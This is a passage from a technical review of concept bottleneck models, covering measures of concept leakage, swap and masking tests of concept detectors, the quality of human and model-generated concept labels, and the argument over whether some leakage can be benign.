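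Makonnen and colleagues' measure, H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C), would detect this code because it treats the layer as a whole. They estimate it with two classifiers. The first predicts the label from the true concepts, and the second from the true concepts and the model's scores. For each classifier, they estimate the remaining uncertainty about the label by averaging −log₂ of the probability it gives the correct label. They then subtract the second average from the first to estimate the leakage.

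For the two signs, the first classifier receives 1, 1, 1 every time, so the best it can do is give each sign a probability of 0.5, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The second might give the correct sign a probability of 0.99 on 99 images out of 100 and 0.01 on the last one, which leaves an average of 0.08 bits. The estimated leakage is the difference, 0.92 bits.

This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, because an overconfident classifier distorts the average. Makonnen and colleagues therefore rescale each classifier's confidence after training. The measure understates leakage if the second classifier fails to find the code, and overstates it if the first makes poor use of the true concepts. Adding data has limited benefit because a layer with 112 yes-or-no concepts has about 5 × 10³³ possible combinations, while the bird dataset has 11,788 images.

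To check the measure, Makonnen and colleagues generated artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage, between 500 and 10,000 examples, and either 50 or 200 concepts. In nearly all configurations, the estimate fell as the true leakage fell. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, gave the most stable results. Some estimates in the smaller configurations were negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information, so the errors can be large. The concept scores in these tests also came from a formula, not a trained detector. The researchers made only a preliminary check on trained soft CBMs and left real datasets to later work.

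On the standard bird benchmark, the measure would be close to zero for any model. The species-wide labels of Koh and colleagues give each species a unique concept list, so the true concepts already determine the label. H(Y|C) is therefore zero, and no concept score can reduce it further. Even a model that does not use beaks or wings could get a perfect result.

### Exchanging detectors and label predictors

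The swap test of Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez exchanges detectors between separately trained models and does not require estimating information. The exchange needs only task labels, but they also compare the detectors with the true concepts to find out why a combination fails.

The pictures of coloured shapes fell into five classes, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. Five models were trained for each value of λ, the weight on concept error, which gives 20 mismatched pairs per value.

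| λ | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, exchanged pairs | Agreement with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

At λ = 0.01, the results for the exchanged pairs varied widely (standard deviation 24.5 percentage points). Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez explain that each model had in effect assigned the concepts in its own order, and a few pairs happened to match.

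On birds, the exchange lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point from the original 70.7%. The weakest of the five detectors scored between 66.3% and 67.5% with every label predictor, including its own. Accuracy therefore depended on the quality of the detector, not on whether the two parts had been trained together. Shuffling the concepts before they reached the label predictor reduced accuracy to about 0.5%, which is chance for 200 species, so the predictor was not merely counting active concepts.

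The bird result shows that the models had no private codes, but it doesn't show that their detectors relied on the right parts of the bird. When every image of a species has the same concept list, a network can recognise the species from the bird's overall appearance and output the list it learned for that species. Two networks that do this would easily pass the swap test.

Saralajew and colleagues compared these lists with the original annotations, in which one crowdworker recorded what was visible in each picture. The two agreed on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, and on about 84% when the comparison included only answers the annotators were sure of. They can differ, for example, when the species list gives a colour for legs that are hidden in the grass, or when a female lacks the plumage shown in most photographs of her species. The detectors in the swap test agreed with the lists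 95.7% of the time. According to Saralajew and colleagues, a detector can agree with the lists much more than 82% of the time only by predicting concepts typical of the species but not visible in the picture.

They also trained classifiers to identify the species from the per-image annotations alone, and the best reached 37.5%. That figure is a rough reference rather than an upper limit, because the annotations contain errors and a good detector might pick up differences in degree that yes-or-no annotations omit. Still, about half of the 70.7% in the swap test is hard to attribute to what a person would see in the photographs.

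A quicker check that needs only one model is to correct it with its own rounded answers and see whether the output changes.

### From an average to a single decision

All these measures are averages, so they don't show whether a particular decision can be trusted, which is what a driver or supervisor needs to know. Suppose a model has 100 concepts, of which only "red border" leaks. The model's average CTL is 0.009, less than a fifth of the ordinary CBM's score in the table above, even though every decision it makes between the two signs depends on the leak.

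Reporting CTL for each concept separately would expose that case, but not a leak that occurs only under rare conditions. If the red-border score separates the two signs only in heavy rain, and 1% of images show heavy rain, the CTL for "red border" can be no higher than about 0.01. Testing only on images with heavy rain would reveal the leak, but someone would have to think of running that test.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez run several separately trained detectors on a single image and measure how much the detectors disagree about each concept. To find which concept makes the decision unstable, they replace the detectors' values for one concept at a time with their average and check how much the disagreement about the label shrinks.

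In one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five detectors all classified the plumage as black but gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species, and leg colour accounted for a substantial part of the uncertainty. Across the test images, disagreement about the label had a correlation of about −0.46 with a correct answer. This is useful for deciding which images a person should review, but too weak to justify accepting an individual decision without review. Detectors that share a leak can also all give the same wrong answer.

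### Hard concepts and what they cost

The oldest remedy is a hard model, which passes on only a yes or no for each concept. In 2022 Havasi and colleagues compared hard and soft models on the bird photographs and on hospital records. The hospital task was to predict a warning score between 0 and 15 from a patient's vital signs, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever" and "mild hypotension".

Their hard model draws a set of 0s and 1s at random according to the detector's probabilities instead of rounding them, predicts the label from that set, and averages the predictions over 200 draws. For the dirty roadwork sign, the symbol had a probability of 0.31. If we treat the other three concepts as certain, the prediction is 0.88 in draws with the symbol and 0.12 in draws without it, which averages to 0.36. Rounding would have given 0.12. Averaging keeps the uncertainty about the symbol in the prediction,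 and independent training keeps the label predictor from learning to use information encoded in the decimals.

A plain hard model predicts each concept separately, so its predictions can be contradictory when concepts exclude each other. If the detector gives "red border" and "blue border" a probability of 0.5 each, a quarter of the draws will have both and another quarter will have neither. Havasi and colleagues therefore added an autoregressive detector, which predicts each concept based on the earlier ones. Once it has drawn "red border", it can give "blue border" a probability near zero.

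| Model | Birds, all concepts correct | Birds, label correct | Hospital, all concepts correct | Hospital, label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

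The concept columns show the share of images with every concept right, so their values are much lower than the averages most papers report. The soft model with λ = 0.01 got every concept right for 0.1% of birds but still identified the species for 82.1%. On birds, the plain hard model was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the best soft model, and the autoregressive hard model was 1.0 point less accurate. On the hospital records, the autoregressive model was the most accurate.

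Part of the advantage may come from the label predictor. On birds, the hard models used one with two layers, while the soft models used a single linear layer, and too simple a label predictor is itself a cause of leakage. The autoregressive model also takes longer to train, needing about 4.6 hours on birds at the reported times, compared with 53 minutes for a soft model. Later researchers did not match its accuracy, getting 76.1% from the same design with 100 rounds of training instead of 200.

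Hard concepts also cannot make up for an incomplete concept list. Havasi and colleagues propose a completeness score, I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X), which is the share of the available information about the label that the true concepts contain. The score is zero for the two signs. When the score is low, a developer could add concepts or a side channel. In the same paper's experiments with shortened lists, adding a side channel raised the hard model's accuracy to that of the soft joint model.

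The bird list is complete by this score, but only because the labels are species-wide. Saralajew and colleagues note that a hard list of concepts can still identify the species under such labels, so making the values hard does not remove species information from the layer. The plain hard model's 79.5% is more than twice what their classifiers achieved with the per-image annotations.

### Penalising surplus information

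Other remedies keep the soft scores and change the training. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise I(X;C), the concept layer's information about the image, while rewarding information about the label. This penalty applies to all information about the image, including the information needed for the concept, whereas the minimal model of Almudévar and colleagues penalises only the information that remains once the true concept is known.

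They added the penalty to six existing designs. The table shows label accuracy before and after for three of those designs, using one of the penalty's two versions. The animal and aPY collections are also sets of photographs with labelled attributes.

| Model | Birds | Animals | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% → 72.7% | 87.6% → 87.8% | 79.7% → 85.0% |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% → 68.9% | 83.6% → 82.3% | not reported |
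| Hard, autoregressive | 76.1% → 77.7% | 88.4% → 87.6% | 87.3% → 87.1% |
| Ordinary network | 91.9% | 89.3% | 86.6% |

The penalty usually doesn't reduce accuracy and often improves it, though both hard models lost about a point on the animal photographs. All the bird models are still far less accurate than the ordinary network.

Galliamov and colleagues measured leakage with an older metric, the oracle impurity score, which estimates the surplus information within individual concepts. On birds, the penalty lowered the soft joint model's score from 4.69 to 2.01. The hard independent model's score fell only from 3.77 to 3.58, which is well within the variation between runs. They then removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the species, and the soft model's score rose to 16.29 without the penalty and 13.26 with it. The penalised model with half the concepts leaked nearly three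 times as much as the unpenalised model with all of them, so a developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on the missing concepts first.

It is also unclear why the penalty works. Galliamov and colleagues tracked the information in the models during training and found that some ordinary CBMs contained less information about the image than the penalised versions. They suggest that ordinary CBMs compress too much and discard useful features along with the rest. If so, the improvement does not come simply from removing information about the image from the concept layer, which was the purpose of the penalty. Tests of six penalty strengths were also inconclusive.

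Moreau and colleagues train with a loss, based on CTL, that penalises leakage directly. It is the squared difference between the label information in the predicted concept and in the true one, divided by H(y). Squaring also penalises concepts with too little information about the label. The loss starts at zero and grows during training, so the detector can learn the concepts first. They also replace the linear label predictor with one that learns a separate curve for each concept and class, to address the problem of an overly simple predictor.

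On the news articles, the loss reduced CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. The new label predictor alone reduced CTL from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error, with almost no change in accuracy. The next table compares the full method with others on the news articles and on 15 of the bird species. CT-CBM selects concepts that are easy to detect and uses a side channel during training, then removes it.

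| Model | News accuracy | News CTL | Bird accuracy | Bird CTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.5% | – | 91.3% | – |
| Independent CBM | 97.3% | 0.027 | 66.2% | 0.032 |
| Label-free CBM | 98.1% | 0.388 | 69.8% | 0.063 |
| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 | 70.2% | 0.029 |
| Full method | 97.7% | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

Accuracy is less than one point below an ordinary network's on news but twelve points below on birds. With a larger version of CLIP as the base, accuracy on birds rose to 85.3%, but CTL was 0.045, higher than the independent model's 0.025. The model also had unusual help on the bird task. Moreau and colleagues gave it a description of each photograph, written from the photograph's annotated attributes, and a road camera has no such text.

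The low CTL is weak evidence by itself, because the training minimises almost the same quantity. The training could in principle move the surplus information into combinations of scores, as in the fur-and-tail code, where neither CTL nor ICL would detect it. The steady improvement under correction on the news articles is evidence against this, but the whole-layer measure would test it more directly.

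Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez try to prevent private codes by training one detector with five label predictors. Each predictor receives the concepts with a random 20% set to zero, so none can depend on a single shortcut. On the coloured shapes with λ = 0.1, accuracy after an exchange rose from 26.1% to 48.6%. Adding a penalty for relying on poorly detected concepts raised it to 50.5%. At λ = 0.01 neither version got above 30%, whereas just setting λ to 1 gave 100%. On birds, the five predictors raised ordinary accuracy slightly, from 70.7% to 71.4%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 69.2%.

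Saralajew and colleagues achieved the largest reduction in leakage on birds by replacing the detector's usual image network with one that computes each feature from a small patch of the photograph. To test how much information about the species the concept scores contained, they trained a separate classifier to identify the species from those scores. Its accuracy fell from 72% with the usual network to 43% with the patch-based one, close to what the per-image annotations support. Joint training raised the classifier's accuracy again and made the concepts less accurate.

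## Do concept detectors respond to what they are named after?

A concept detector without leakage can still be poor if it responds to something that usually accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself. Its readings are correct on ordinary test images, where the two occur together, but fail when one appears without the other.

In the roadwork example, traffic cones usually stand near the sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test set has 500 roadwork signs, 485 of them with cones nearby, and 500 other signs, 15 of them with cones nearby. A detector for "construction-site symbol" that responded only to cones would be right on 97% of the images. Its task leakage score would be zero, because the true symbol determines the label. But the detector would miss all 15 roadwork signs without cones, such as one the crew put up before setting out the cones.

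Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a bound on how well such a substitute can do. Suppose that s other concepts serve as cues. Each cue appears in at least a share β of the images, and when it appears, it gives the right value for the target concept with probability at least 1 − α. Some detector that uses only the cues then has an error of at most

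α + (1 − β)^s.

The second term is the chance that no cue appears, assuming the cues occur independently. With six cues, each present in half the images and wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.016, or about 6.6%. A detector could therefore report a bird's tail colour correctly 93% of the time without using the tail.

### Where detectors look

In an early test, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, for detectors trained on the bird photographs. One of its three methods, integrated gradients, starts from random noise, gradually turns it into the photograph, and adds up each pixel's effect on the concept score along the way. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods highlighted the leg.

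Joint and independent training gave similar maps but differ in leakage. In a separate experiment on the knee X-rays, Margeloiu and colleagues trained models with only one concept each. Predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave an average error (RMSE) of 0.69 across the ten concepts. The joint models had an average error of 0.47, which is only possible if the predicted concept value carried information beyond the concept itself. The independent models had an average error of 0.68, so independent training seems to have solved the leakage problem on X-rays. On birds, however, it did not direct the detectors to the right body part.

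The maps are weak evidence by themselves. They cover only a handful of photographs, and there is no count of how often they highlight the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues also suspected that existing saliency methods might not suit concept detectors. A more direct test is to alter the image and see whether the detector's reading changes.

Raman and colleagues did this. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine it, such as the tail for "tail colour". A detector respects locality if changes outside that region leave its reading alone. They test this in three ways:

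- **Worst-case changes:** search for the alteration outside the region that moves the reading the most.
- **Natural changes:** among real images with the same true value for the concept, find the one with the most different reading.
- **Masking:** black out the concept's own region, then the regions of unrelated concepts, and compare the effects.

For the first test, they drew pictures with up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. They chose each shape independently, so a detector could not learn to infer one position from another. Every detector reached perfect accuracy, but changes outside the region could still shift its output by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Deeper networks were more affected, even with the same number of parameters. Stopping training early, penalising large weights and training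 on altered images did not fix the problem without reducing accuracy.

However, the search could change the outside pixels without limit, and searches of this kind fool most image networks. The result shows that irrelevant pixels can change a reading, but not that they do so in ordinary photographs. Masking is more realistic, since mud or a parked van can block part of a camera's view. The next table gives the average change in a reading on the bird photographs and on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the concepts are objects such as bowls. The probabilistic CBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over possible vectors.

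| Model | Birds, own region masked | Birds, unrelated region masked | Scenes, own region masked | Scenes, unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | – | – |
| Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On birds, hiding the relevant part changed the detectors' outputs hardly more than hiding an unrelated one. In one photograph, the detector still gave the tail colour after the tail was masked, and Raman and colleagues conclude that it inferred the colour from the body or head. The small size of the changes is weak evidence of a fault, because most of the 112 attributes are absent from any given bird, and a good detector for "red tail" should read near zero both before and after someone covers a brown tail. The gap between the two columns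 is more informative, and it is sizeable only for the ordinary CBM on everyday scenes.

Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding and probabilistic models, partly because worst-case changes moved these models' readings less (0.72 and 0.64, compared with 1.00 for the ordinary CBM). The table is a reason for caution about that advice, because stability is a flaw when a reading hardly changes after its own evidence disappears.

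Saralajew and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the test on bird images. They blurred body parts only for concepts marked as present, so that a good detector's score would have room to fall. In a concept embedding model, blurring the body part a concept referred to lowered its score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.017 more than blurring a random area. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. An operator watching the concept scores would have seen almost no change in them when the prediction changed.

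Their patch-based detector did respond to the parts its concepts name. Blurring the named part lowered a concept's score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. But the detector responded mostly to the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of concepts for those parts by only 0.135.

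Because each score comes from one patch, Saralajew and colleagues could also check where that patch was. They counted a hit if the distance from the patch to the correct body part was within 15% of the diagonal of the box around the bird.

| Training labels | Head concepts | Body concepts |
|---|---|---|
| One list per species | 80% | 18% |
| Separate labels for each photograph | 59% | 46% |

The head is the best clue to a bird's species, so when every photograph of a species has the same concept list, the head also predicts the belly and wing concepts. Labelling each photograph separately weakened this shortcut, but even then only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts were in the right place. Restricting a detector's input limits where its evidence can come from, but the labels determine which of the available evidence it learns to use.

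### Labels made by people

Koh and colleagues used majority vote to make a list of attributes for each species, and cut the original 312 attributes to 112. If a list gives a leg colour but the legs are hidden in an image, training penalises the detector for failing to find that colour, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to recognise the species.

According to Saralajew and colleagues, in about 65% of the conflicts between the lists and the annotations of single photographs, the annotator saw an attribute that the list marks as absent, so hidden parts are not the main source of error. The vote had marked these attributes as absent because annotators saw them in only a minority of the species' photographs. The positive entries are unreliable too. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) found in *SUB* that, for 17 common attributes, when a species list marks the attribute as present,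 the annotations of single photographs agree in only 57.5% of cases.

Species lists also limit variety, since 200 species provide at most 200 combinations of attributes. A detector trained on them has little chance to learn that a black wing can occur without the other features of a crow. Raman and colleagues trained detectors on different shares of the available combinations and applied their test of natural changes. Training on more combinations reduced the differences between images with the same true value. With half of the combinations, the difference was 0.06 on the drawn shapes and 0.14 on the birds and everyday scenes. They recommend collecting large datasets in which the concepts occur in many combinations.

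*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues that labelling each image separately avoids the errors of the bird lists, because annotators can mark only the concepts they see in it. But in the original bird annotations, some crowdworkers marked body and tail attributes in pictures that showed only a head.

Other datasets have similar faults. *Measuring What Matters* reviews the ten datasets that researchers use most often for CBMs. Six have noisy concept labels, five are missing some values, and eight include concepts on which competent people can disagree. Every dataset has at least one of these problems, and CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, has all three.

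### Labels made by models

Many newer CBMs, including label-free ones, learn from concept labels produced by a vision-language model such as CLIP. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with human ones on the bird dataset, Shapes3D and CelebA. Shapes3D contains computer-drawn scenes, and the models predict "red pill" from 42 concepts. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities, and the models predict the person's gender from 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses".

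They tested three labellers: CLIP, Grounding DINO (which locates whatever matches a phrase), and a small version of LLaVA (which answers questions about pictures). Precision is the share of "present" labels that were correct, and recall is the share of present concepts that the labeller found.

| Labeller | Shapes3D, precision / recall | CelebA, precision / recall | Birds, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
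| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The models' labels were worst on the images people find easiest, which show computer-drawn solids. Debole and colleagues suspect that these images are too unlike the photographs the models learned from. If a model labels every pill-shaped solid as a cylinder, a detector trained on those labels will learn to do the same. Consistent errors like this do more damage than a crowdworker's occasional slips, which partly cancel out over many images.

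All three labellers are small and old by current standards, and Debole and colleagues left out larger ones because of their cost. A current model would probably do much better on colours and simple shapes, but it would not fix a flaw in the prompt they gave LLaVA, which named the image's class before asking whether the concept was present. A model that is given the word "crow" can answer "yes" to "black wings" without using the picture, which is the same fault the species lists had.

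Bad labels can also come from the concept list itself if a language model writes it. Debole and colleagues found "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "loud, rasping voice" in published concept lists for bird photographs. No labeller can correctly mark a voice in a photograph, but a detector trained on those labels will still learn something and display it under that name.

To see how the labels affected the finished models, they devised a leakage measure called LEAK. It works as follows:

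1. Sort the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Train one linear classifier to predict the label from the true values of the first ℓ concepts, and another to predict it from the model's values for the same concepts.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k, count negative gaps as zero, and average.
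5. Divide by Z, which is 1 minus the average F1 of the classifiers that used true values. This sets the maximum at 1.

In symbols,

LEAK = (1/(kZ)) Σ max(0, F1_model(ℓ) − F1_true(ℓ)).

For example, suppose there are two concepts. The true values give F1 scores of 0.5 with only the weaker concept and 0.9 with both, while the model's values give 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, which average 0.15. Z is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so LEAK is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5. The 0.3 gap arises because the weaker concept's displayed value was useful when it should have been nearly useless.

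In the journal version, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) add that a wrong concept value counts as leakage only if such errors systematically help predict the label across the whole dataset. They also point out that the measure does not depend on which label predictor a developer trained, or require knowing in advance which concepts should be irrelevant.

The results below are from the 2025 version. Each cell gives the label F1 score, the concept AUC, and LEAK, in that order. LaBo and the label-free CBM rely on CLIP, and VLG-CBM relies on Grounding DINO.

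| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| CBM, LLaVA labels | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |

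On birds, the label-free model had a concept AUC of 0.25, against 0.91 for the CBM with human labels, even though it predicted the species about as well and had less leakage. A buyer who saw only the accuracy and leakage figures would have no reason to prefer the CBM. LEAK measures surplus information about the label, so it does not detect when a concept's value has little to do with its name.

An average concept AUC of 0.25, well below the 0.5 of random guessing, would mean that the detectors tended to score images without a concept higher than images with it. Debole and colleagues blame the poor labels, but these would better explain values near 0.5 than values so far below it. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the AUC values themselves.

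They also measured disentanglement, which is 1 if each displayed value is informative about only one true concept and 0 if it is equally informative about all of them. The models with human labels scored between 0.74 and 0.99. Those with machine labels scored between 0.18 and 0.39, except that VLG-CBM reached 0.60 on birds, where Grounding DINO's labels had been good. This suggests that accurate machine labels can support usable detectors, and that a developer has to check the labels separately for each task.

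### Separating a concept from its companion

The most direct check is to test the detector on images that separate the concept from its usual companion. Bader and colleagues generated 38,400 such images of birds, each changing one attribute of a known species, for example a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to produce an ordinary blue jay when prompted for such a bird, so the team generated each image in parallel with one of a bird that normally has the attribute, and linked the two during the early steps. A vision-language model selected the best 50 of every 500 images. People then checked a sample for each attribute and discarded the unreliable combinations. They judged 98.9% of the remaining labels correct.

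| Detector | New attribute found | Old attribute reported absent | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, species lists | 40.8% | 51.6% | 95.9% |
| Joint CBM, species lists | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% |
| Independent CBM, labels per photograph | 32.8% | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 100% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 87.2% | 77.9% |
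| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

The first two columns should be read together, because a detector that always answers "absent" scores 0% and 100%. The separate networks did almost exactly that. The CBMs trained on species lists were about 96% accurate on real photographs, but they missed most of the new crowns and wings and reported the old ones about half the time. Training on labels for each photograph reduced the false reports but didn't help the detector find the new attribute. The concept embedding model did best, but such a model's scores hardly changed in the blurring test, so an auditor should run both tests. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the pictures being generated. Testing the same detectors on generated birds with nothing changed would show how much.

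CLIP and similar models had the same difficulty. The best of them picked the new attribute 46.8% of the time when asked to choose among the options for one body part, compared with 92.4% for people. The smallest CLIP model chose the old attribute 27% of the time, although that attribute was no longer in the picture. A CBM trained on labels from such a model can therefore learn to confuse a species with its features.

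For the roadwork detector, an auditor would need four groups of photographs: signs with cones, signs without cones, cones without signs, and neither. A detector that responds to cones instead of signs would get the first and last groups right and the other two entirely wrong. An average over ordinary traffic would hide those errors because the other two groups are rare. The difficult part is thinking of what else the detector might respond to, which could be rain, a particular type of road or the yellow of a works vehicle. The auditor would also need many photographs from the rare groups, since even 300 without an error only rule out an error rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence.

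The auditor needs correct labels for these photographs from a different source than the one that labelled the training data. If the same model labelled both sets, high concept accuracy may only show that the detector has copied that model's mistakes. At least two people should label each photograph independently, without being told its class, and with "not visible" as a possible answer. Where they disagree about a concept, the detector's accuracy on it can't be measured reliably, and the concept may need a clearer definition before anyone relies on the detector's output for it.

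## Must leakage be removed, or can it be made harmless?

Most remedies so far try to remove surplus information from the concept layer. The usual reason, given by Almudévar and colleagues, is that if a concept's value also encodes something else, a correction changes both, and nobody can tell what the correction did. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a useful model usually needs some leakage, and that training can make it harmless. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues replied that the proposed conditions do not prevent harm. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote that reply, which keeps the aim of controlling leakage and adds another training loss.

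### The argument for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga starts from the premise that concept lists are usually incomplete, because labelling every training image is expensive and developers cannot foresee every concept a later task will need. Asking a language model to write the list does not solve this. Models built that way are still less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their lists are also incomplete. The method also needs concepts that people can put into words and a language model that knows the field.

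If the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage has to lose accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga trained CBMs on the bird photographs with lists of different lengths, and short lists reduced the accuracy of independent models more than that of models whose training allows more leakage. The remaining premise, that people will not accept a large loss of accuracy in return for a more interpretable model, is a value judgement for which Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies. The label predictor must therefore be able to use information that the named concepts do not contain.

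The bird data support the step about accuracy less well than they seem to. The incomplete version of the task keeps 22 of the usual 112 concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that a hard model identified 69.6% of the birds with all 112 concepts and 47.9% with 22. But a linear classifier given the true values of those 22 concepts reached 84.9%, so most of the 22-concept model's errors came from misread concepts, not from missing ones. A better detector could avoid some of these errors without leakage, but not all, because the concept labels are assigned by species and can include features hidden in a particular photograph.

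The case is stronger for animal photographs. With 9 of 85 attributes, the hard model scored 68.2% and a model with extra unnamed units scored 91.8%. Predicting labels from the true values of the nine attributes gave only 76.2%, so even a perfect concept detector would have left most of that gap, at least with a linear label predictor.

### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage divides what the model stores for each concept into two parts. A correction changes the named part, C̄ᵢ, and leaves the remainder, Rᵢ, alone. In a model with a side channel, the remainder is the set of unnamed units, which all the concepts share. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

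- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The remainder contains all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the true concepts.
- **Localisation:** I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ), where −i stands for all concepts except i. The named part adds as much information about the label as the true concept would.

The leaky red-border score in the two-sign example fails both because the model has no remainder to supply the missing bit, so the score supplies most of it.

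An unnamed unit that separates the two signs would meet both conditions, provided the red-border score no longer differed between them. An operator could then set "red border" to 1 without accidentally cancelling the roadwork alert.

Localisation also rules out a solution in which the unnamed units store the complete answer on every task. The named concepts would then add nothing to the prediction, even those that should matter.

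To train for sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss called L_int. For each training image, the program replaces every predicted concept with its true value, leaves the unnamed units as they are, and measures the error on the label:

L_int = E[−log P_f(y | g(x | C := c))].

Here g(x | C := c) is the concept layer after all the replacements, and P_f is the probability the label predictor assigns to the correct label y. The developer weights L_int by λ_int and adds it to the usual concept and label losses. In a model without unnamed units, a very large λ_int amounts to independent training.

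L_int is linked to sufficiency through its minimum. If the label predictor is flexible enough, that minimum is H(Y|C,R), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts and the remainder are known. This equals H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). The first term depends only on the data, so the minimum can fall only if R carries more of the missing information about the label. The proof assumes that a correction replaces the named part and changes nothing else.

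The proof does not guarantee localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it because neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that works. If training always supplies the true value of "triangular", the network has little need to store triangularity again in the unnamed units.

One experiment gives this idea some support. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network on the birds with L_int but no loss for predicting concepts correctly, and overwrote 22 of its internal values with the true concepts when computing L_int. The values the network itself produced in those 22 positions came to predict the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. This shows that the concept information had reached those positions, but not that the rest of the network lacked a copy.

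### A bird model with 500 unnamed units

The main test used a model with the 22 bird concepts, 500 unnamed units, and λ_int set to 5. Espinosa Zarlenga compared it with an independent CBM that had the same 22 concepts but no side channel.

| Measure | Independent CBM | 500 unnamed units, with L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Top-five weights shared with an independent CBM | 4.45 | 4.31 |

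For the last row, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights for each species and counted how many appeared on both models' lists. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points shared an average of 4.45 of the five. The model with unnamed units shared 4.31, although its five came from 522 inputs. The difference is not statistically significant. The same design trained without L_int shared only 2.01.

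Without L_int, correcting concepts hardly affected the model's accuracy, but with it, corrections raised accuracy above the level that the independent CBM reached with all 22 concepts corrected. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* found the same difference in a model with 500 unnamed units, whereas a model with 20 responded to corrections even without the extra loss. The loss therefore seems to matter most when the side channel is large. It adds little training time, about 10% in one concept embedding model.

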